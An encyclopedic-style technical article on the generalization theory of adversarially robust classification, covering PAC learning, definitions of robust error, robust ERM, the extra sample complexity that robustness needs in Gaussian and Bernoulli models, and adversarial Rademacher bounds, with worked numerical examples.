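# Generalization theory of adversarially robust learning

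## What does it mean to learn a classifier that withstands attack?

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with classifiers that stay correct when an opponent alters their inputs. A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Generalization theory is the mathematical study of what a finite set of training examples can guarantee about later inputs, which an opponent may have altered. The opponent acts only after training, which researchers call an evasion attack. They call tampering with the training data poisoning.

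Most of the literature follows from a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In one of their examples, the network classified an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. They coined the term "adversarial example". Battista Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently, and the problem had come up in spam filtering years before, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019).

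### The guarantee without an opponent

The theory builds on a framework that has no opponent in it: probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown probability distribution $D$ produces pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label, 0 or 1. The learner, which is an algorithm, receives $m$ such pairs, each an independent draw from $D$ (the shorthand is i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed), and outputs a classifier $h$. The error of $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

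$$\mathrm{err}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,].$$

The training sample may be unrepresentative, so a guarantee requires the error to be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size $m$ that achieves this. In the PAC framework, the same $m$ must work for every distribution $D$, so the guarantee is called distribution-free.

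For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 from 0.5 upward and 0 below. The learner is given that the rule is a threshold but not where it lies, so it places its own threshold $t$ somewhere between the largest example labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. Its error is $|t-0.5|$, the length of the stretch it mislabels. This error can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $m$ training examples fell within $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, or none fell within $\varepsilon$ above it. The chance of that is at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^m \le 2e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which drops below $\delta$ once $m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$. For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, 185 examples are enough.

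For richer classes of rules, the sample complexity depends on the VC dimension $d$ (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have $d=1$ because a single point can get either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Straight lines in the plane have $d=3$. A class is PAC learnable exactly when $d$ is finite, and the best possible sample complexity is then $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor.

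That rate belongs to the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class has zero error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner's error only has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in the class. The number of samples needed rises to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, for the same reason that it takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin with 50% heads from one with 51%.

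A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper one may output any classifier. The distinction makes no difference for thresholds, because a majority vote of three thresholds is the middle one. It matters for intervals, because the majority vote of $[0,3]$, $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$ covers $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$ but not the space between, and no single interval does that. In ordinary learning, requiring a proper learner does little harm, because empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the class member with the fewest training mistakes, is proper and close to optimal.

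The dual VC dimension $d^*$ also matters for learners that predict by vote. It is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles, so that each input is a function that assigns a label to every classifier. It governs how many voters are enough to approximate a much larger vote on all inputs at once. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives the general bound $d^* < 2^{d+1}$, and some classes come close to it. For linear classifiers, $d$ and $d^*$ are equal or at least polynomially related.

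### Adding the perturbation map

The opponent enters through a perturbation map $U$, a rule that gives, for each input $x$, the set $U(x)$ of altered inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. For images the standard choice is the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, under which every pixel may change by at most a fixed radius $r$. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define the robust error of a classifier as the probability that a fresh example has at least one allowed perturbation that the classifier gets wrong:

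$$R_U(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\exists z\in U(x):\ h(z)\neq y\,].$$

If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the formula reduces to ordinary error. The adversary cannot choose $x$, which is still drawn at random from $D$. But the words "there exists" mean that the adversary has full knowledge of $h$ and can search $U(x)$ without limit. The learner knows $U$ in advance.

The norm and the radius are part of the specification, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, and a classifier that is robust under one choice may fail under another. High dimension helps the attacker under $\ell_\infty$. Suppose a classifier adds up 1,000 coordinates and compares the sum with a cutoff. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.01 in the same direction shifts the sum by 10, although no single coordinate changes noticeably.

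If the adversary can move an input on the line by at most $r=0.05$, even the true threshold, $t=0.5$, has robust error 0.10. For example, an input at 0.48 has label 0, but the adversary can move it to 0.51, where the classifier outputs 1. The adversary can change the output in this way for every input within 0.05 of the threshold on either side.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an identity: robust error equals ordinary error plus boundary error, the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within the attack radius of the decision boundary. A threshold at 0.52 has ordinary error 0.02 and boundary error 0.08, which again makes 0.10. Every threshold within 0.05 of the true one has robust error exactly 0.10, because moving $t$ to the right removes robust errors on the left of 0.5 and adds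 equally many on the right. Robust error rises beyond that distance.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme version of the example. They divide the interval into stripes as wide as the adversary's reach and alternate the labels from stripe to stripe. Every input is then within reach of a boundary, so the classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy has a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers 1 has ordinary and robust error of 50%, which makes it better by the robust measure. With a single threshold, the constant classifier becomes better by this measure when $r$ exceeds 0.25.

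If no inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and $r$ is still 0.05, any threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 has zero robust error. The task is then robustly realizable, whereas without the gap it was realizable only in the ordinary sense. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, warns that authors use "realizable" for both situations. Robust realizability is a much stronger assumption, because the perturbation sets of inputs from different classes must not overlap.

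### Minimizing robust error on the sample

Nobody can compute $R_U(h)$ directly, because $D$ is unknown. The natural substitute is the average over the training sample, and the rule that minimizes it is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM):

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1[\,\exists z\in U(x_i):\ h(z)\neq y_i\,].$$

For thresholds, RERM first shifts every example with label 0 to the right by $r$ and every example with label 1 to the left by $r$, the most damaging moves available. It then chooses the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the shifted points. On the task with the gap, ordinary ERM might choose 0.41, which has zero ordinary error but a robust error of 5%, because an attacker can push inputs between 0.36 and 0.40 across it. RERM keeps its threshold at least 0.05 from every training point whenever it can, and given enough examples near 0.4 and 0.6,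 its threshold falls in the safe zone.

Neural networks allow no such shortcut, because the worst perturbation depends on the current state of the network. Adversarial training, the approximation that practitioners use, alternates between two operations. For each training example it searches $U(x)$ for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss, and then it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed input. The training procedure approximates RERM in several places at once:

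- A smooth surrogate loss replaces the count of mistakes, which is NP-hard to minimize in general even when the radius is zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out.
- Gradient methods replace the exact search over $U(x)$. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) names the fast gradient sign method, which moves each coordinate by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear score this finds the true worst case. For a deep network it is a first-order guess.

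An imperfect search can miss harmful perturbations but never yields false ones, so robust error measured with a weak attack is an underestimate. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, follows their identity more closely. It minimizes a loss with one term for ordinary accuracy and another that penalizes changes in output within the perturbation set, with an adjustable weight between them.

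The robust generalization gap is robust error on fresh data minus robust error on the training data. With a small sample, the training robust error can be zero even when the true robust error is not. In the threshold task with no gap between the classes, ten training examples all miss the vulnerable band between 0.45 and 0.55 with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. The threshold at 0.5 then has a training robust error of zero and a true robust error of 0.10.

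The standard justification for RERM is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the gap between robust error on the training set and on the underlying distribution is small for every classifier in the class at once. Montasser notes that in practice this gap can be large even when the corresponding gap in ordinary error is small. He also proves that for some perturbation maps, RERM fails on classes that ordinary ERM learns easily.

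### Which label should a perturbed input have?

$R_U$ compares the classifier's answer on the altered input $z$ with $y$, the label of the original. Gourdeau and colleagues call this constant-in-the-ball robustness, since the ideal classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Their alternative is exact-in-the-ball robustness, which requires each perturbed input to get its own true label, so the classifier errs if some $z\in U(x)$ has $h(z)\neq c(z)$, where $c$ is the true labelling.

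Neither definition is stricter than the other, as the earlier input $x=0.48$ with $r=0.05$ shows. If the classifier is the true threshold at 0.5, the adversary can move $x$ to 0.51, where the classifier outputs 1. This is an error under the constant-in-the-ball definition, because $x$ had label 0, but not under the exact-in-the-ball definition, because 0.51 has label 1. If the classifier's threshold is instead 0.54, the adversary can push $x$ no further than 0.53, so the output stays 0. The constant-in-the-ball definition then gives no error, but the exact-in-the-ball definition gives one at 0.51, where the classifier outputs 0 and the true label is 1.

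Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found a further variant in the literature, which counts any change of prediction, $h(z)\neq h(x)$, and ignores the truth altogether. On the line, without the gap, the definitions give these values for $r=0.05$:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
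| Threshold at 0.50 (the truth) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Threshold at 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

A classifier that is wrong half the time gets a perfect score in the prediction-change column, so that measure is not enough on its own. The exact-in-the-ball error jumps from zero for the true threshold to about 0.10 for a threshold that is only slightly off, because it counts every input that an attacker can move into the tiny interval where the two thresholds disagree. This sensitivity makes some very simple classes impossible to learn under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

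The constant-in-the-ball definition also has a drawback, since the true rule itself can have positive robust error. Gourdeau computes an example where inputs are strings of random bits, the true label is 1 if three particular bits are all 1, and the adversary may flip one bit. The true rule has error 1/2, while the rule that always answers 0 has error 1/8. If the label is instead the parity of some of the bits, the adversary can always change it with one flip, so the true rule has robust error 1 under every distribution.

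The constant-in-the-ball definition has the advantage that a learner can evaluate it using only the training examples and the classifier. Exact-in-the-ball error depends on the true labels of points outside the sample, which the learner would have to request. The constant version also makes sense when labels are noisy and no true labelling $c$ exists. Diochnos and colleagues nonetheless argue for the exact version as the general default, because only that version guarantees that the adversary has caused a real misclassification.

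The two definitions agree when no allowed perturbation changes the true label, as on the line with the gap. Whether real data meet this condition varies. Gourdeau contrasts photographs of boats and dogs, where a small change does not turn one into the other, with handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. Most of the distribution-free theory uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, which seems reasonable for small radii on photographs. Readers still have to check which definition is in use, sometimes within a single paper. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) introduces the problem with the exact-in-the-ball definition but states its formal definitions with the constant-in-the-ball one.

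### Existence, data and computation

A trained classifier may be vulnerable because no robust classifier exists, because the sample was too small to identify one, or because finding one takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish these possibilities and add a more hopeful one, that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Evidence about one explanation is of little help in judging the others.

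Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the task and the perturbation map. On the line without the gap, no threshold gets below a robust error of 0.10 at $r=0.05$, whatever the sample size. For images, Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence that a fairly robust classifier exists. It also matters whether the chosen class contains such a classifier, because the agnostic benchmark is the best robust error within that class, which can be high if the class is poorly chosen.

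Sample size decides how close a learner gets to that benchmark. On the line without the gap, every threshold within 0.05 of the truth attains the best possible robust error, so 74 examples suffice to reach it with 95% confidence, compared with 185 for an ordinary error of 0.02. The attack raises the best possible error here but makes it easier to reach, while on other distributions it makes the best error harder to reach.

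Bubeck and colleagues use an elimination argument to show that robust learning can require a modest number of examples. Suppose a finite list of candidate classifiers contains one with zero robust error. A candidate whose robust error exceeds 1% makes no mistake on $m$ examples with probability at most $0.99^m$, so the chance that any such candidate does so is at most the length of the list times $0.99^m$. For 95% confidence, 991 examples are enough with 1,000 candidates, 1,682 with a million, and about 7,200 with $2^{100}$, because the sufficient number grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

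That last case also shows that computation can be an obstacle. The 7,200 examples are enough to determine a good classifier, but a learner that tests the candidates one by one would have to go through about $10^{30}$ of them. A faster algorithm may exist for a particular class, as it does for thresholds, where sorting the examples is enough. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task for which they prove that no algorithm in a broad family can find a robust classifier efficiently, even though a modest sample is enough to determine one and an ordinary classifier is easy to find.

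## Why can robust accuracy need more examples than ordinary accuracy?

For a threshold on a line, an attack made the best achievable error easier to reach. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a high-dimensional distribution where an attack makes it much harder. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier there, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, whatever model or algorithm the learner uses. In the rest of this section, $d$ means the input dimension (the number of coordinates), not the VC dimension.

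### Two Gaussian classes

The model has two equally likely classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and an unknown mean vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size about 1. An example of class $y$ is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The value of $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With $d=10{,}000$, for instance, $\sigma$ can be six times the size of a typical mean coordinate. A single coordinate then gives almost no information about the class, but all 10,000 together are enough to identify it.

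The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results. It uses this sample mean as a weight vector $w$ and answers with the sign of the score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the sum of the products $w_ix_i$. Schmidt and colleagues prove the following about it, for an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to $r$:

- One example gives an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability, if the constant in the noise level is small enough.
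- One example also gives 1% robust error if $r\le\frac14 d^{-1/4}$.
- For larger radii up to $\frac14$, order $r^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 1% robust error.

They also prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm. If the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$ and the learner has fewer than order $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, its expected robust error is almost one half, which is essentially no better than always giving the same answer.

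### The sample mean with 10,000 coordinates

For class $+1$, the score has average $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The most damaging attack moves every coordinate by $r$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Class $-1$ is the mirror image. The robust error of a linear classifier therefore has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use for more general Gaussian classes:

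$$R_U(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-r\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

The rows below use $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6$ and $r=0.25$. The coordinates of $\theta$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so $\theta$ has length very nearly 100, and the average score before the attack is about 10,000 in every row.

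| Weights | Standard deviation of score | Loss to the attack | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1 example | 3,650 | 12,100 | 0.3% | 72% |
| Mean of 2 | 2,620 | 8,690 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| Mean of 3 | 2,160 | 7,190 | under 0.01% | 10% |
| Mean of 4 | 1,900 | 6,310 | under 0.01% | 2.6% |
| Mean of 5 | 1,720 | 5,710 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| The true $\theta$ | 600 | 1,990 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

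With one example, each weight is a mean coordinate of size about 1 plus noise of size 6. This noise does little harm to accuracy on clean inputs, because it multiplies independent noise in the input, and the products have random signs and largely cancel. An attacker, however, matches each change to the sign of its weight, so all the changes push the score in the same direction, whether the weights are signal or noise. Averaging $m$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt m$, which weakens the attack. The last row shows that a robust classifier exists, so the only difficulty is finding it. At a radius of 0.025, one example already gives a robust error of 0.8%.

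Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) note in *Kernels, Data & Physics* that when there is no attack, one can rotate the coordinates until the mean vector lies along a single axis without changing the noise distribution. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each of the original coordinates by up to a fixed amount, so rotation changes the problem.

Five examples instead of one is a modest increase. The general guarantee is much more conservative than this calculation, because its constants require noise of at most $d^{1/4}/32$, about 0.31 here, and $64r^2\sqrt d=400$ examples.

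### Why no algorithm escapes

To show that the sample mean is not simply a poor choice, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution and bound the robust error averaged over these draws.

1. They reverse the order of the draws. Picking $\theta$ first and the training sample second gives the same joint distribution as picking the sample first and then $\theta$ from its posterior, the distribution of $\theta$ given the sample. For $m$ examples with sample mean $\bar z$, the posterior is normal with mean $\mu=\frac{m}{\sigma^2+m}\bar z$.
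2. Given the sample, a fresh example of class $+1$ is normal around $\mu$, and one of class $-1$ is normal around $-\mu$ with the same spread. The classifier depends only on the sample, so it is already settled at this point.
3. If no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $r$ in size, the attacker may subtract $\mu$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. Both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier gets half of them wrong on average.

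The last step is to estimate the size of $\mu$. Each coordinate has standard deviation $\sqrt{m/(\sigma^2+m)}$, and the largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that. With $d=10^8$, $\sigma=60$ and one example, a typical coordinate of $\mu$ is 1/60 and the largest is about 0.1, well within a radius of 0.25. The attacker only needs to cancel the small part of $\theta$ that the learner can infer from the sample, and could not cancel $\theta$ itself, whose coordinates have size about 1. When a coordinate of the mean has size 1, a single example has the correct sign there only 50.7% of the time, so the learner is close to guessing the sign of each weight.

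The simplified bound gives robust error of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$ whenever $m\le r^2\sigma^2/(8\ln d)$. The next table compares this bound with the sample mean at $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.6\,d^{1/4}$.

| Dimension | Examples for 1% ordinary error | Examples for 1% robust error, sample mean | Examples with which every algorithm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 | 5 | bound excludes nothing |
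| $10^8$ | 1 | 172 | 1 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1 | about 15,100 | up to 101 |

At this noise and radius, the simplified bound is vacuous below about 39 million coordinates, whereas a color photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that the number of extra examples needed for robustness grows without limit as the dimension rises. It gives no usable number for a particular image dataset.

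The attack in the proof is also weaker than the definition of robust error allows. The attacker computes one perturbation per class from the training sample and applies it to every fresh input of that class, without looking at the classifier. The same perturbation therefore works against every learning algorithm, even if the model is kept secret. A shift of the two class means by $\mu$ between training and use would have the same effect without an attacker. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the error above one half, as the 72% in the first table shows.

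### Binary inputs and thresholding

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, changes the inputs but keeps the ordinary problem about as easy. Here $\theta$ is a string of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. In an example of class $y$, each coordinate $i$ equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\frac12+\tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example again gives 1% ordinary error.

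Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.125$, so each coordinate agrees with its class 62.5% of the time. A classifier that uses one labeled example as its weights gives a fresh input an average score of 625 for the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 100, so ordinary mistakes are very rare. But because every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, an attack of radius 0.1 lowers the score by 1,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong. More data helps only up to a point. Even with $\theta$ itself as the weights, the average score is 2,500, which an attack of radius 0.25 reduces to zero. Once the radius exceeds $3\tau$, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6.

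For linear classifiers, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the robust error stays near one half with fewer than order $r^2d/\log d$ examples. A few examples leave the learner unsure of the sign of every $\theta_i$, so the expected agreement between its weights and $\theta$ is small compared with $\|w\|_1$, while the attacker can always lower the margin by $r\|w\|_1$. Linear classifiers can only withstand radii of order $d^{-1/4}$ in this model, and at such radii the bound is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, as in the Gaussian model, despite its factor of $d$.

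Adding one non-linear step to the classifier removes the need for extra examples. Before scoring, the classifier replaces each coordinate with $+1$ if it is at least 0 and with $-1$ otherwise. An attack of radius below 1 can turn a 1 into 0.1, but thresholding turns it back into 1. The robust error therefore equals the ordinary error, and one example is enough at every radius below 1. Thresholding cannot undo attacks on Gaussian inputs in this way, because the noise could have produced any nearby value.

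The two models have similar sample complexity without an attack, but under attack their sample complexities differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Ordinary accuracy on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much data a robust classifier will need. The lower bound on robust sample complexity applies to every classifier in the Gaussian model, but only to linear classifiers in the Bernoulli model.

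### The 2018 experiments

Schmidt and colleagues tested these ideas on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (photographed house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They used adversarial training with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

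On MNIST the networks reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test data. On CIFAR-10 a wide residual network fitted the training set fully even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87% (the paper's text misprints this as an error rate), so it failed to generalize mostly when under attack. In 2018 no published method exceeded 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even against a mild adversary.

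The main experiment trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the one before, and attacked every network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The result for each subset size and test radius is the best over the training radii and network sizes tried. On all three datasets, a given level of robust accuracy took considerably more examples than the same level of ordinary accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show ordinary accuracy leveling off well before robust accuracy did.

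These curves fit the theory but don't establish that the Gaussian mechanism was at work in photographs. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, and a shortage of network capacity or a weak optimizer would also lower robust accuracy. The thresholding experiment is better evidence, because theory predicted its result. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, as in the Bernoulli model. Replacing the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer significantly reduced the number of examples needed for good robust accuracy, although it also reduced what the network can represent. At a radius of 0.1, networks with this layer and no adversarial training had nearly the best robustness then available. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not binary, the layer made no significant difference.

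Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, but they also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise in real images may be smaller than in the model, or the learner may have prior knowledge about $\theta$, for instance through the network's architecture. The lower bound averages over all directions of $\theta$, so it does not rule out an algorithm that works only for the directions found in real images. Several 2019 papers showed that, in the Gaussian model, the extra examples don't need labels.

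### When the best robust error is itself higher

Dan and colleagues study how fast a learner approaches the best possible robust error, rather than the fixed 1% target used so far, for any two Gaussian classes with opposite means and a shared covariance. Their lower bound again uses one fixed shift per class. The most effective shift moves the two means towards each other as far as the perturbation set allows, and any classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on the shifted problem. The excess over the best robust error is of order $e^{-s^2/2}\,d/m$, up to lower-order terms, where $s$ is the distance from the shifted mean to the origin in units of the noise. They give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate.

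For a mean vector of length 5, unit noise and an attack limited to Euclidean distance 0.2, $s$ falls from 5 to 4.8 and the excess error grows by a factor of 2.7. If the attacker can move inputs by up to 2, the factor is about 3,000. This factor can be a small constant or exponential in the dimension, depending on the attack radius and the separation of the classes.

The sample mean can fall short of this stricter standard because it converges to the classifier that is best without an attack, which may not be the best one under attack. Dan and colleagues simulate a case with 50 coordinates and radius 0.1, where the mean vector is 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The attacker can cancel the 49 small coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them and has a robust error of 15.9%. The classifier that the sample mean converges to still uses them, and its robust error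 is 19.9% even with unlimited data. Their algorithm subtracts the attacker's best shift from the estimated mean before computing the weights. It also inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more examples than coordinates, so these rates apply to a different regime from the case of five examples in 10,000 dimensions.

### Well-separated classes

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) object in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that such gaps come from a difference in the best achievable errors. In the Gaussian problem, the ratio of the excess error to the best achievable error is of order $d/m$ both with and without an attack. They therefore study data on which some linear classifier has zero robust error.

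In the earlier threshold task with no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.10 shrinks the range of perfectly robust thresholds to the single point 0.5. A learner that places its threshold halfway between the closest examples of the two classes has zero ordinary error once that threshold falls between 0.4 and 0.6. But its expected robust error after $m$ examples is about $0.5/m$ if the inputs are uniform outside the gap. To do better, it has to see examples very near 0.4 and 0.6.

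In $d$ dimensions the boundary can also tilt, and the number of such edge examples grows with $d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every learner and every sample size $m$, there is an exactly separated distribution on which the learner's expected robust error is at least of order $d/m$. On the same distributions, the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap on both sides of its boundary, has an ordinary error of order $1/m$. The result holds for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$, including $\ell_\infty$.

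Robust learning does not need the extra examples when the classes are far enough apart. If a boundary separates them even after every input has expanded to its full perturbation set, with a further margin $\gamma$ left over, robust error of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2m)$ is achievable, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the expanded data. The algorithm is a perceptron with adversarial training. It goes through the examples once, finds the worst perturbation of each, and, if the current classifier gets that perturbed input wrong, adds the input multiplied by its label to the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the bound as independent of dimension, and $d$ does not appear in it explicitly. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, however, $\Delta$ is at least $2r\sqrt d$, so the bound still depends on the dimension unless $\gamma$ grows with it.

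Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$ with or without an attack, so their distribution-free rates are of the same order in both cases. On particular distributions, a wide margin lets ordinary learning beat the worst-case rate, but robust learning cannot always do the same. Robust learning can therefore need more examples on those distributions, which is compatible with the 2026 results that robustness needs no extra data in the distribution-free worst case.

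## How do Rademacher bounds change when inputs can be perturbed?

Linear classifiers have the same VC dimension with and without an attack, so VC dimension cannot measure how much harder an attack makes generalization on a given dataset. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure because it depends on the training inputs and the size of the classifier's weights. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) and *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) independently extended it to attacks.

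### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity is a measure of how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Give each of the $m$ training examples a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and look for the function in the class $H$ whose values agree best with the signs. The average agreement is the complexity:

$$\mathfrak R_S(H)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\ \sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

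A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can match every sign pattern has complexity 1. Linear scores $\langle w,x\rangle$ have complexity at most $WB/\sqrt m$ if the weights have Euclidean length at most $W$ and the inputs have length at most $B$, because $m$ such inputs with random signs mostly cancel, and their sum has length at most $B\sqrt m$ on average.

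Let $\ell_F$ be the class of losses that the classifiers in $F$ produce, with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\ell_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on fresh data and $\hat R$ the average loss on the sample. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018, so the complexity term decides whether the bound is useful.

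The usual loss here is the ramp loss, which depends on the margin $yf(x)$. The margin is positive when the answer is correct. The ramp loss is 1 for wrong answers, 0 for margins of at least $\gamma$, and falls linearly in between. It changes by at most $1/\gamma$ per unit of margin, so $\mathfrak R_S(\ell_F)\le\mathfrak R_S(F)/\gamma$. The ratio $W/\gamma$ matters more than $W$ alone because doubling all the weights also doubles the margins.

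For the robust version, one replaces each loss with the worst loss over the perturbation set. The worst-case loss still lies between 0 and 1, so the same theorem applies without a new proof. The complexity of the class of worst-case losses is the adversarial Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_F)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\ \sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\ell(f(z),y_i)\Big].$$

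Twice this complexity, plus the confidence term, bounds the robust generalization gap of every classifier in the class at once. Yin and colleagues note that the largest gap in the class is at least on the order of the complexity. A particular trained classifier may have a much smaller gap. Hanneke and Shaeiri recount that RERM can fail in the realizable setting, which could not happen if the complexity always shrank as data accumulated, so for some perturbation maps it does not shrink.

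### The linear case

As in the Gaussian model, the most damaging $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $r$ on a linear classifier lowers the margin from $y\langle w,x\rangle$ to $y\langle w,x\rangle-r\|w\|_1$. If $\tilde F$ denotes the class of these reduced margins, and the weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$, then

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\ \Big\langle w,\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i\Big\rangle-r\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big].$$

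The inner product alone gives the ordinary complexity. The other part depends on the sum of the signs, which is typically of size $\sqrt m$. If the sum is positive, this part is largest at $w=0$, where it is zero. If the sum is negative, it is largest for the weights with the greatest $\ell_1$ norm. Under the constraint $\|w\|_p\le W$, those are weights of equal size $Wd^{-1/p}$, whose absolute values add up to $Wd^{1-1/p}=Wd^{1/q}$, with $1/p+1/q=1$. Taking both cases together,

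$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\le\mathfrak R_S(F)+\frac{r\,W\,d^{1/q}}{2\sqrt m}.$$

Yin and colleagues proved this without the factor of one half, and proved a lower bound of the same order. They also proved that the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one. This holds because flipping all the signs and replacing $w$ by $-w$ keeps the inner product the same but changes the sign of the penalty. The two sign patterns are equally likely, so the penalty cancels when we average over them. Choosing the weights separately for each pattern can only increase that average.

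For $p=1$, the exponent $1/q$ is zero, so the dependence on dimension disappears. The constraint then limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, so the attacker can lower the margin by at most $rW$ in any dimension.

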